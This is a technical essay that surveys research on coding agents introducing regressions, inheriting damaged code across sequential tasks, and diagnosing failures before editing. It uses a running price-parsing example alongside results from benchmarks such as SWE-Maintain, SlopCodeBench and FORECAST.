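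Some faults are in the design, so no edit to the failing function can fix them. Suppose the shop that uses the price module starts to receive lists from a supplier who writes 12.50 as "12,50". `parse_price` receives only the text of one price, which doesn't show whether a comma separates thousands or decimals. A model could make a new test pass by adding a guess based on the number of digits after the comma, but the function would still read "1,200" as 1200 when a supplier means 1.2.

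The missing information has to come from whoever knows where the list came from, so both functions need a new parameter:

```diff
-def parse_price(text):
-    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
+def parse_price(text, decimal="."):
+    thousands = "," if decimal == "." else "."
+    return float(text.replace(thousands, "").replace(decimal, "."))

-def load_rows(lines):
+def load_rows(lines, decimal="."):
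...
-            price = parse_price(text)
+            price = parse_price(text, decimal)
```

This patch is several times longer than the guess and changes two interfaces. But the default value keeps existing calls working as before, and malformed text still raises `ValueError`. If the agent changed only `parse_price`, a direct test of that function would pass, but `load_rows` would still read "12,50" as 1250.

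## Broken behaviour that later changes inherit

When the tests miss a regression, the damaged code becomes the starting point for the next task. In the price module, the misdirected second repair passed all ten tests but left prices of `None` in the rows. Suppose the next task is to add a function that finds the lowest price:

```python
def lowest_price(rows):
    return min(price for name, price in rows)
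```

For the file with a desk at 12, a lamp at "n/a" and a pen at 5, this function would return 5.0 in the original module. In the damaged one it raises a `TypeError`, because Python cannot compare `None` with a number. The failure report points to the new function, even though that function is correct. An agent that copies `price or 0` from `cart_total` removes the error, but the function then returns zero as the lowest price.

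An agent that skips `None` gets the right answer, but the average is still wrong and the program now has two workarounds for one fault. Code built around the fault also makes the fault harder to remove. If a later feature lists products without a price by looking for `None`, the correct repair, restoring the `ValueError`, will break that feature.

### Reports that mix old and new faults

If someone now adds a test for the average, it will fail alongside the tests for whatever the agent is currently building. The test report won't show which failures come from the old fault and which come from unfinished work.

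Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, gave agents mixed reports of this kind for up to 20 rounds. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for one that is, on average, 71 commits and 233 days later. In every round, one agent reads all the tests that should pass in the later version but currently fail, and writes up to five requirements. A second agent then edits the code. The folder of failing tests contains both tests for features that nobody has written yet and tests that an earlier round broke.

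Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. Neither agent was allowed to run tests, so they could not catch a regression before the round ended. Agents with normal access to tests would probably do better. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to establish a general trend.

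### Agents extending their own code

The agents in *SWE-CI* began with code that people had written. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models start from an empty folder and extend their own programs through three to eight checkpoints. For example, a program that searches source code first handles only Python files, then two more languages, then patterns based on the structure of the code, and so on. The agent starts each checkpoint with a fresh conversation and never sees the tests.

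No model solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed every test for the new requirements at 55 of the 196 checkpoints (28.1%). At 26 of those 55, its program failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint, so it passed both new and old tests at only 14.8% of all checkpoints. Not all of these failures are regressions, because some of the older tests had never passed.

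Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each branch. Each function *f* has a mass

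mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose a program has one function with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 12 and 25 lines, and five functions with a CC of 4 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √25 = 60 and the small ones have 4 × √9 = 12 each, so erosion is 60/120, or 50%. If an agent adds a feature with eight branches and 11 lines to the large function, its mass grows to 20 × √36 = 120 and erosion rises to 67%. Putting the feature in a new function would have lowered erosion to about 40%.

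Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and from a cyclomatic complexity of 13 to 92. Across all checkpoints, erosion averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub.

The share of programs that passed the checkpoint's core tests, which cover behaviour stated in the specification, fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The later checkpoints may just be harder, and Orlanski and colleagues did not test this by starting them from better code.

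### Starting the same task from different code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of inherited code from the difficulty of the task by running 98 larger development tasks in seven projects from two starting points. Models scored above 80% when each task started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they continued from their own code. They kept adding features at a nearly steady rate while regressions accumulated.

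Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked for the source of such a gap. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each run with both GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once starting from their own.

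The systems solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because on the first task, where both runs began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests for an earlier task before the new task began. The table shows these cases separately.

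| Agent's own starting code | Later tasks | New and earlier tests pass: from developers' code | New and earlier tests pass: from own code | Change in new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage was indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks that they could not check or that the earlier changes had already solved. On the remaining tasks, agents scored 2.7 points higher on the combined measure when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

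The 1.9% is low partly because of how success was defined. An agent had to repair the old failures as well as solve the new task, although it was not asked to repair them and the tests were hidden. The 7.6-point drop is measured only on the new task, so it does not have this problem.

In the python_unidiff project, a fault from one task carried over into the next. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. The developers made the string behave like an open file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it reused the line-splitting code and failed again.

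The 68% includes failures other than regressions. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so at least some of the failing tests covered missing work. In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, some of which may reflect a reasonable design that differed from the developers'. When the old failures consisted only of wrong results, performance on the new task was still 4.4 points lower.

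Most tasks in these benchmarks add or change features. All the tasks in *SlopCodeBench* do, and only 90 of the 300 in SWE-Maintain are bug fixes. The results therefore show how inherited damage harms later changes, but not how often repairs cause that damage.

### Chains of bug fixes

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in total. On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when developers had fixed the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own patches. The later bugs were not inherently harder. In chains of three, GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2%, 70.4% and 75.9% of the first, second and third bugs when it started from correct code, but 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2% when it continued from its own patches.

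In the simplest of Jin and colleagues' three agent setups, 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model had fixed when it started from correct code. In about 40% of these 318, the new patch broke a test that had been passing, so one faulty repair can lead to another. Where they could trace the failure to a file shared with an earlier bug, the earlier patch had usually changed too little, which was about nine times as common as changing too much.

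The gap may be somewhat inflated. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had solved most of the bugs from correct code, which favours that starting point. They also acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that no earlier bug report mentioned, so an agent could fix exactly what it was asked to and still leave the next task impossible.

### A gap without failing tests

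Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that the disadvantage persisted even when the inherited code passed the tests, so failing tests do not explain all of it. Using their CodeThread framework, they took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and deleted the bodies of the functions that each task would later change. A model rewrote those functions from a description. Patel and colleagues kept the rewrite only if, like the original, it passed all the pass-to-pass tests and failed all the fail-to-pass tests. The same model then attempted the task separately from the human code and from the rewrite.

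The table covers the 406 tasks for which all four models produced a usable rewrite. The totals are calculated from the published results for each type of task.

| Model | Bug fixes solved: human code | Bug fixes solved: agent code | All tasks solved: human code | All tasks solved: agent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 56.2% | 52.4% | 52.2% | 42.6% |
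| GPT-5 | 49.5% | 50.0% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.4% | 56.2% | 53.4% | 47.3% |

The average drop was 5.5 points, although GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks either way. The largest drop on a single benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

Patel and colleagues then examined the tasks that a model solved from only one of the two starting points. When the rewrite changed the human code's behaviour by validating input or handling errors differently, the odds that the model succeeded only from the human code were 1.83 times as high. Differences in complexity and length between the two versions did not predict which one would lead to success.

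Changes like these can pass every pass-to-pass test, as returning 0.0 for "n/a" did in the price module. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* may therefore be measuring damage in code that SWE-Maintain would treat as a clean starting point.

The link to individual failures is weaker. A language model labelled changed behaviour of any kind as the direct cause of the failing test in only 54 of the 262 cases where the human code led to success and a behaviourally different rewrite did not. But chance also produces such cases, because each model attempted each task only once from each starting point. In total, 292 tasks succeeded only from human code and 162 only from agent code. If chance produces equal numbers of both outcomes, about 130 tasks remain to be explained, and 54 is a substantial part of that.

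### Whether untidy code is to blame

Direct measures of untidy code predict later failure poorly. In *SlopCodeBench*, one such measure, erosion, had effectively no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167, so untidy code may make later work slightly more expensive without making it fail more often.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to avoid needless checks, long functions and similar habits. For GPT-5.5, it cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which all tests passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other GPT models also wrote much tidier code with the prompt, but their share did not improve. The prompt changed more than tidiness, but if untidy code were the main obstacle to passing the tests, the results should have improved somewhat.

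The comparison in SWE-Maintain is less conclusive than it looks, because the cases in which agents' code passed all earlier tests were easier. Even when they started from the developers' code, agents fully succeeded in 54.3% of those cases, compared with 23.7% of the others. Untidy code might matter more on the harder tasks. It might also make agents more likely to break something, but looking only at code that passes the earlier tests would miss that harm.

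The sequences were also short, and the median project had 1,744 lines of Python, few enough for an agent to read in full. Untidiness may cause more problems in a large program after dozens of changes.

The two paired experiments also disagree less than their headline results suggest. For clean starting code, Pan and colleagues' interval of −3.8 to +1.6 points for the new task alone allows a modest disadvantage. Patel and colleagues' average drop of 5.5 points lies outside that interval, but their second task always changed the functions the agent had just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones.

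In parse_crontab, another SWE-Maintain project, code that passed every earlier test still caused a later failure. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to make the library run under Python 3, which lacks the function `xrange`. The developers defined the name once for the whole module, while the agent replaced only the calls that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` again. The third task was a small change to how the library reads weekdays, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because the name was undefined.

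## Finding the cause of a failure before editing

Several of the bad repairs described so far began with a failure report that the model followed too literally. In the price module, the report for the comma test ended with a `ValueError`, and the model stopped the function from raising one. An agent can catch such a mistake before it edits anything by answering five questions:

1. Does the failure happen again?
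2. Is the fault in the code, the test, the specification or the environment?
3. Where does the wrong value first arise, as opposed to where it surfaces?
4. What must change, and what must stay the same?
5. Which observation would prove the diagnosis wrong?

### Diagnosing the comma bug

To reproduce the failure, the agent runs the comma test by itself on the unedited module, then calls `parse_price("1,200")` directly. Both raise the same `ValueError`. If either had worked, the agent would need to find out why before editing. Another developer might already have fixed the bug, as in FixedBench, or the test might fail only when it runs after another test.

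Python's `float` rejects commas whatever the computer's language settings, so the environment did not cause the failure. The test would be wrong if the comma in "1,200" marked a decimal, and the agent can check this in the price list. If other lines contain prices like "12.50", the list uses a point for decimals, so the comma almost certainly separates thousands and the fault is in the code. If no line shows which is meant, the specification is ambiguous and the agent should ask someone who knows where the list came from.

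`load_rows` passes "1,200" to `parse_price` exactly as it appears in the file, and the conversion fails there. This bug is easy to find because the error occurs in the function that contains it. The cause of the `TypeError` that followed the bad repair was harder to find, because an agent would have had to trace the `None` from `cart_total` back to `parse_price`.

The agent has to read the callers to decide what must stay the same. A search for `parse_price` finds only one caller, `load_rows`, which skips a line when `parse_price` raises `ValueError`. The table compares the module's requirements with the behaviour of two repairs.

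| Text | Before any repair | Needed afterwards | Repair that returns `None` | One-line fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,200" | `ValueError` | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 |
| "12.50" | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| "n/a" | `ValueError` | `ValueError` | `None` | `ValueError` |
| "12,50" | `ValueError` | Undecided | 1250.0 | 1250.0 |

Returning `None` fixes the comma case but changes the result for "n/a", so the agent can reject that repair before writing it. The last row shows that the one-line fix also assumes commas can be ignored. The old function rejected "12,50" and `load_rows` skipped the line, but both repairs turn it into 1250.0. If such a line can occur, someone has to decide what value "12,50" represents.

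The agent can also test its diagnosis without editing. If the comma is the only problem, `parse_price("1200")` must return 1200.0 in the unedited module. The bad repair is based on a different idea, that the function should not raise an error at all. That would be plausible only if no caller relied on the error, but `load_rows` relies on it by catching `ValueError`.

### Better explanations and more repairs

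Models can often repair a fault once they know what it is, but may fail to identify it themselves. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested this by separating explanation from repair. After a program failed its tests, one stage explained the failure in words and the next used the explanation to rewrite the program. This let them change who wrote the explanation while keeping the same model for the repair.

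In one study, 16 programmers explained why 40 programs written by GPT-4 had failed, producing two explanations for each program. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations per program, then made 25 repair attempts from every explanation. 33.3% of the attempts passed with GPT-4's own explanations, compared with 52.6% with the programmers' explanations. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

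GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. Seven of the programmers' explanations expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did. The programmers also suggested a different overall approach slightly more often, so part of their advantage may have come from better plans rather than better diagnoses.

Replacing a weak model's explanations with a stronger model's also helped. Without such help, repair was often no better than writing a new program. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each one once, the pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each one ten times, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs.

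Newer models repair their own code more reliably. Olausson and colleagues found that self-repair helped the weaker models little on harder problems, whereas all seven 2024 and 2025 models that Arimbur tested improved, though on easier tasks. Good explanations still help. In *FeedbackEval* and *Seq@K*, advice worked much better when its author knew the solution or the grading criteria. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites a similar result by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models often fail to locate errors they can correct once someone points them out.

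Very small models may not be able to use the information. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did no detectably better with test output than with a bare notice of failure. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse when they saw their failed program than when they tried again without seeing it, because their next attempt stayed too close to it. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also studied small models but is more favourable to test results, attributing the useful part of feedback to facts from running the code rather than to the model's own criticism.

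### Pairing a failing input with a passing one

Comparing an input that fails with a similar one that works can narrow down the cause. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContrastRepair*, automated this for GPT-3.5:

1. Run the tests and sort the inputs to the faulty function into failing and passing ones.
2. If no passing input resembles the failing one, make small random changes to the failing input until the function handles one of the variants. This works only for bugs that cause an unexpected error, because otherwise the system cannot tell whether the new output is right.
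3. Select up to two pairs of similar inputs, and give them to the model with the faulty function, the stack trace and the code of related functions.
4. Run all the tests on the model's patch. If any fail, update the pairs and continue from that patch.
5. After three failed attempts in a row, go back to the original function and choose pairs again, up to 40 times in total.

The similarity of a failing input *f* and a passing input *p* is

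*δ*(*f*, *p*) = 1 − *d*(*f*, *p*) / max(length of *f*, length of *p*)

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbouring characters that turns one into the other. The system uses only pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

In the price module, "1,200" and "1200" differ by one deletion and the longer text has five characters, so their similarity is 0.8. The only difference is the comma, which the pair therefore isolates. But "1,200" and "n/a" have no characters in common, so their similarity is 0 and the system would never pair them. The method can therefore help to find the cause, but it does not show the model that malformed text must still raise an error.

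Kong and colleagues discuss a Java bug in `createNumber`, which accepted hexadecimal numbers starting with "0x" but not "0X". The failing input "-0Xfade" and the passing input "-0xfade" differ only in the case of one letter. If the passing input were "0xfade", the minus sign would differ too, and the model might attribute the failure to the sign. That pair has a similarity of 0.71, so the threshold alone would not exclude it.

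Another bug made the same function crash on "1eE", which is not a valid number. The function should have raised a `NumberFormatException`, as it did for the similar input "eE1", which therefore counted as passing. Given this pair, GPT-3.5 added the missing length check, whereas ChatRepair wrongly changed how the function searched for the letter "e".

ContrastRepair fixed 143 of 337 Defects4J bugs, compared with 124 for Kong and colleagues' own version of ChatRepair. ChatRepair's published result was higher, at 162, which they attribute mainly to its larger number of attempts. To isolate the effect of the pairs, they used 106 bugs for which they could build at least one.

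| Test inputs in the prompt | Bugs fixed correctly, of 106 |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| One failing | 32 |
| Two failing | 33 |
| One failing and one passing | 35 |
| Two failing and two passing | 37 |

The passing inputs helped the system fix only a few more bugs, and the prompt always identified the faulty function. Returning to the original code seems to have helped too. With the same limit of 120 attempts, the system fixed 21 bugs when it started over after every three failures and 15 when it started over after every ten. An agent whose diagnosis has failed may therefore do better to undo its edit than to build on it.

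### Comparing what happens inside the program

Two runs can also differ in ways that aren't visible in their inputs. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORECAST, a tool that diagnoses failures without using a language model. During failing and passing tests, it records which branches run, which conditions hold, how values compare and which functions call each other. At each function that both kinds of run reach, it looks for the observation that best distinguishes failing runs from passing ones. It then adds up to ten of these observations to the bug report, in the order in which they occur.

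To score an observation, let *tp* and *fp* be the numbers of failing and passing runs in which it holds, and *fn* and *tn* the numbers of failing and passing runs in which it does not. The score is

(*tp* · *tn* − *fp* · *fn*) / √((*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*))

Suppose one test fails and nine pass. A condition that holds only in the failing run scores 1. One that holds in the failing run and three of the passing runs scores 6/√216, or about 0.41. FORECAST normally discards conditions that score below 0.6.

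Five repair agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 solved an average of 48.5% of 300 SWE-bench tasks without the list and 70.9% with it. When the same agents ran Qwen3.5 27B, they averaged 31.2% without the list and 56.1% with it.

FORECAST built its lists from the benchmark's own tests, which three of the five agents could not see. Some of the gain could therefore come from access to the tests rather than from the diagnosis. To separate the two effects, Smytzek and colleagues tested one of these agents, mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5, with different additions to the bug report.

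| Added to the bug report | Tasks solved, of 300 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 |
| A list from a different bug in the same project | 119 |
| Only the locations from the correct list | 125 |
| The ten methods most associated with failing tests | 126 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 |
| The correct list in random order | 150 |
| The correct list | 198 |
| The correct list, the failing tests and their output | 234 |

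The test output accounted for about 40% of the gain from the correct list, so most of the gain came from comparing runs. The order of the observations also mattered a lot, presumably because it shows how the failure develops.

Locations alone hardly helped. This is consistent with Tyen and colleagues, because these locations show where the runs differed, which is often not where the fault is. Only 12% of the lists named a line in the part of the code that the developers changed. Agents gained almost as much when the list named no file from the developers' fix.

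RepairAgent, which could already run the benchmark's tests, gained the most. With Haiku, it solved 268 tasks, up from 133. It could keep trying until the grading tests passed, so some of its patches might overfit those tests. One of the researchers examined 50 of the successful patches and judged that 45 behaved like the developers' fixes.

FORECAST needs a failing test before the repair starts and takes a median of 40 minutes of computing time per bug. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026, so the gains may be smaller for models that diagnose better on their own.

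### Finding the right file but fixing the wrong part

Stronger agents usually find the relevant file but can still misjudge what to change in it. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Among the tasks that no agent solved, 12 needed no more than ten changed lines in one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to poor judgement about where or how broadly to change the code, often because the agent patched a symptom.

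One of these bugs was in the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution setting on high-resolution screens. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so the setting doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure. The best agent tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that handle displays. The developers kept the doubling and restored the original value when saving, which took three lines.

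The doubled value was correct on the screen and became wrong only in the saved file. To find where a value first goes wrong, an agent therefore needs the expected value at each stage, which a trace of the actual values does not provide.

Some of the 12 failures may be the benchmark's fault, since flawed tests and descriptions were common among the hard tasks that OpenAI audited.

### When the description causes the failure

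If a model misunderstands what a program should do, correcting the code line by line may not help. *From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) presents DualFix, a system that changes the task description instead. When a program fails, a second model rewrites the description using the first failing test, and the original model writes a new program from it. If the new program also fails, DualFix rewrites the original description using general rules that do not depend on the error.

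The rules for rewriting the description may clarify what it already contains but must not add facts. One rule replaces mathematical symbols with words, so that "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" becomes "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". The researchers started with six handwritten rules and had a model revise, delete and combine them over ten generations. They kept a revised or shortened set only if it led to more solved practice problems than the set it came from.

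The table shows how many of the initially failed programming problems each method fixed. In ordinary repair, the model saw its code and the error and had one attempt to correct the code.

| Model | Problems | Failed at first | Ordinary repair | Rules only | DualFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 194 | 4.6% | 11.9% | 20.1% |
| | APPS | 268 | 2.2% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Codestral-22B | LiveCodeBench | 190 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
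| | APPS | 253 | 5.9% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 72 | 27.8% | 36.1% | 44.4% |
| | APPS | 108 | 20.4% | 27.8% | 30.6% |

Akli and colleagues report that DualFix fixed three to five times as many problems as ordinary repair, but this holds only for the two older models. With Haiku, it fixed only about 1.5 times as many. DualFix also had two attempts, while ordinary repair had one.

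With the rules alone, the model had only one attempt but still did better than with ordinary repair in all six comparisons. This suggests that wording caused some of the failures, but the model also started over instead of editing its failed program. A comparison with neutral rewording would show how much of the gain came from starting over.

The problems were self-contained puzzles with complete descriptions. A bug report in a real project may lack information that no rewording can supply. If a user writes only that prices with commas are wrong, rewording the report won't show whether "12,50" means twelve and a half.

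### Writing down what must stay the same

Some commercial tools now make agents state the limits of a repair before they begin. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox*, a post by the makers of Amazon's coding agent, describes such a workflow. The agent first writes a bug condition *C*, which identifies the inputs that trigger the bug, and a postcondition *P*, which defines the correct result for them. These give two requirements for every input *x*:

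- Fix: if *C* holds for *x*, the new code's result satisfies *P*.
- Preservation: if *C* does not hold for *x*, the new code behaves exactly as the old code did.

The agent also proposes a cause, and the user can correct all of this before the agent writes any code. Next, the agent writes tests for both requirements and runs them on the unedited program. The fix tests should fail with the error that the proposed cause predicts, and the preservation tests should pass. If the fix tests pass, or fail for another reason, the agent looks for a different cause. It edits the program only after the results match the prediction, and then runs both sets of tests again.

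For the price module, the tests might look like this:

```python
def old_parse_price(text):
    return float(text)

def result(parse, text):
    try:
        return parse(text)
    except ValueError:
        return "ValueError"

def test_fix():
    for text, price in [("1,200", 1200.0), ("3,450", 3450.0)]:
        assert result(parse_price, text) == price

def test_preservation():
    for text in ["5", "12.50", "n/a", ""]:
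        assert result(parse_price, text) == result(old_parse_price, text)
```

The repair that returns `None` passes the first test but fails the second on "n/a". The patch that handles only the exact text "1,200" passes the second but fails the first on "3,450". The one-line fix passes both, but it would fail if someone added "12,50" to the preservation test, so whoever writes *C* has to decide whether that text is part of the bug.

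Kiro generates hundreds of inputs for such tests instead of listing a few by hand. The post illustrates the method with a crash when deleting from a search tree and a memory leak in the messaging system Apache RocketMQ, both of which needed a one-line fix. It gives no success rates and no comparison with an agent that skips these steps, so it does not show that the method works better. Performance problems and timing errors are also hard to express as tests of this kind, according to the post.

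Preservation tests treat the old behaviour as correct, so they also protect any other bugs in the old code. If the agent misunderstands the bug report, *C*, *P* and the tests can all contain the same mistake, which is why the user's review matters.

### How well tested each step is

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and no experiment has tested all five questions together.

| Step | Evidence |
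|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Mixed. On FixedBench, it reduced unnecessary edits reliably only when the agent could also choose to change nothing. |
| Compare failing and passing cases | Experimental. The gains were small for ContrastRepair and large for FORECAST. |
| Read the code before editing | Correlational only. |
| Check whether the description is unclear | Experimental for programming puzzles, but not for bugs in real projects. |
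| List what must stay the same | Indirect. A general request to preserve code reduced over-editing, but no experiment here isolates a written list. |
| Name an observation that would refute the diagnosis | Reasonable engineering, with no direct test. |

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across 19 agents). But stronger models both read more and solved more. Each agent also waited about as long on simple tasks as on complex ones, so the delay may reflect the model's general habits more than the needs of the task.

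A model asked for a diagnosis may not give a useful one. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) reports trials on C, C++ and Rust code. In one, the model completed none of three repair tasks when it received generated notes about the failure, and one of three when it did not. In another, two of six attempts succeeded with a generated note and a record of the program's run, and none of six succeeded without the note. These samples are too small to show whether the notes help.

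The same trials showed that a repair can succeed even when the explanation behind it is partly false. A passing patch therefore does not confirm the diagnosis, and an agent should check its explanation separately before leaving it in a comment for the next developer.

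## Finding the tests at risk and rejecting harmful patches

An agent can diagnose a bug correctly and still break a caller it did not know about, so it also has to check that each patch preserves behaviour that worked before. The price module's ten tests run in a moment, but a large project may have thousands of tests that take hours. An agent working there first needs a short list of the tests its edit is most likely to break. Producing that list is a form of impact analysis.

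### Ranking tests by their links to the edited code

Alonso and colleagues' tool, TDAD, reads a Python project without running it and represents it as a graph of files, functions, classes and tests. Five kinds of link connect them: a file contains a function or class, a function calls another function, a file imports another file, a class inherits from another class, and a test exercises a function or class.

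The links from tests to code matter most, but they are the hardest to establish because projects organise their tests differently. TDAD first matches names, linking `test_prices.py` to `prices.py`. If that fails, it tries shorter versions of the test file's name. If several files match, it chooses the one in the nearest folder.

When a file changes, TDAD looks for tests that are linked to it in any of four ways. Each kind of link has a weight and a confidence value, and the test's score is

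score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

| How the test is linked to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Depends on the file that contains it | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| Imports the file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

A test with several links keeps its highest score. TDAD treats scores of at least 0.8 as high priority and scores below 0.5 as low, and lists at most 50 tests by default. Alonso and colleagues chose the values by judgement and later tuned them. Each kind of link has one confidence value, so the formula yields only four scores and in effect ranks the four kinds of link in a fixed order.

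Suppose an agent edits `parse_price`. The comma test calls that function directly and scores 0.965. The test that adds up a file with a malformed line calls `load_rows`, which calls `parse_price`, so its calls give it a score of 0.658. A test that builds its own rows and passes them to `average_price` never reaches `parse_price` through its calls, so only its link to the source file would put it on the list.

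The agent receives a text file that lists the related test files for each source file, without these scores. It also receives 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the list, run the related tests and repair any failures.

### Fewer broken tests, but not fewer breaking patches

In the experiment with a compressed Qwen3-Coder 30B described earlier, Alonso and colleagues compared three sets of instructions on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 15 minutes per task. The first set was the default. The second told the agent to work test-first, writing a failing test before changing the code. The third combined the test-first instructions with the map of related tests.

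| | Default | Test-first | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with no patch | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one | 26 of 86 (30.2%) | 25 of 75 (33.3%) | 25 of 74 (33.8%) |

The paper reports the last figure as 33.3%, but 25 of 74 is 33.8%. Either way, the share of patches that broke something did not fall.

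Alonso and colleagues conclude that the map cut regressions by 70% and that test-first instructions without a map are worse than none. Both conclusions depend on a few tasks. The next table shows how many pass-to-pass tests each patch broke on five of them.

| Task | Pass-to-pass tests | Default | Test-first | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 | 322 | 322 | 4 | 12 |
| astropy-8872 | 80 | 80 | 80 | No patch |
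| django-13089 | 352 | 4 | 352 | No patch |
| django-11532 | 148 | No patch | 148 | No patch |
| django-11299 | 103 | No patch | 103 | No patch |

With the map, the agent broke 407 fewer tests than with the default instructions, and 390 of that difference came from the two astropy tasks. On one, it avoided breaking tests by submitting nothing. On the other, the test-first instructions worked slightly better without the map, so the map is unlikely to explain the improvement. The whole rise in broken tests under the test-first instructions came from the three Django tasks, where the agent broke 603 tests, compared with 4 under the default instructions.

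On the other 95 tasks, the share of tests broken was 1.84% by default, 1.59% with test-first instructions and 1.74% with both the instructions and the map. Leaving out the worst cases underestimates the damage, but it shows that the three groups were otherwise almost the same.

When a patch fails every test for a task, it is usually because a file no longer loads. Running any one of the 322 astropy tests would have revealed that, even without a map.

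The agent left 25 tasks without a patch under test-first instructions alone and 26 with the map. This small difference gives little support to Alonso and colleagues' suggestion that the agent submitted fewer patches with the map because it held back when the map showed a risk.

One result does support rejecting harmful patches. In all three groups, no patch both solved its task and broke a pass-to-pass test. If the agent could have run those tests and discarded every patch that broke one, it would have lost no solved tasks.

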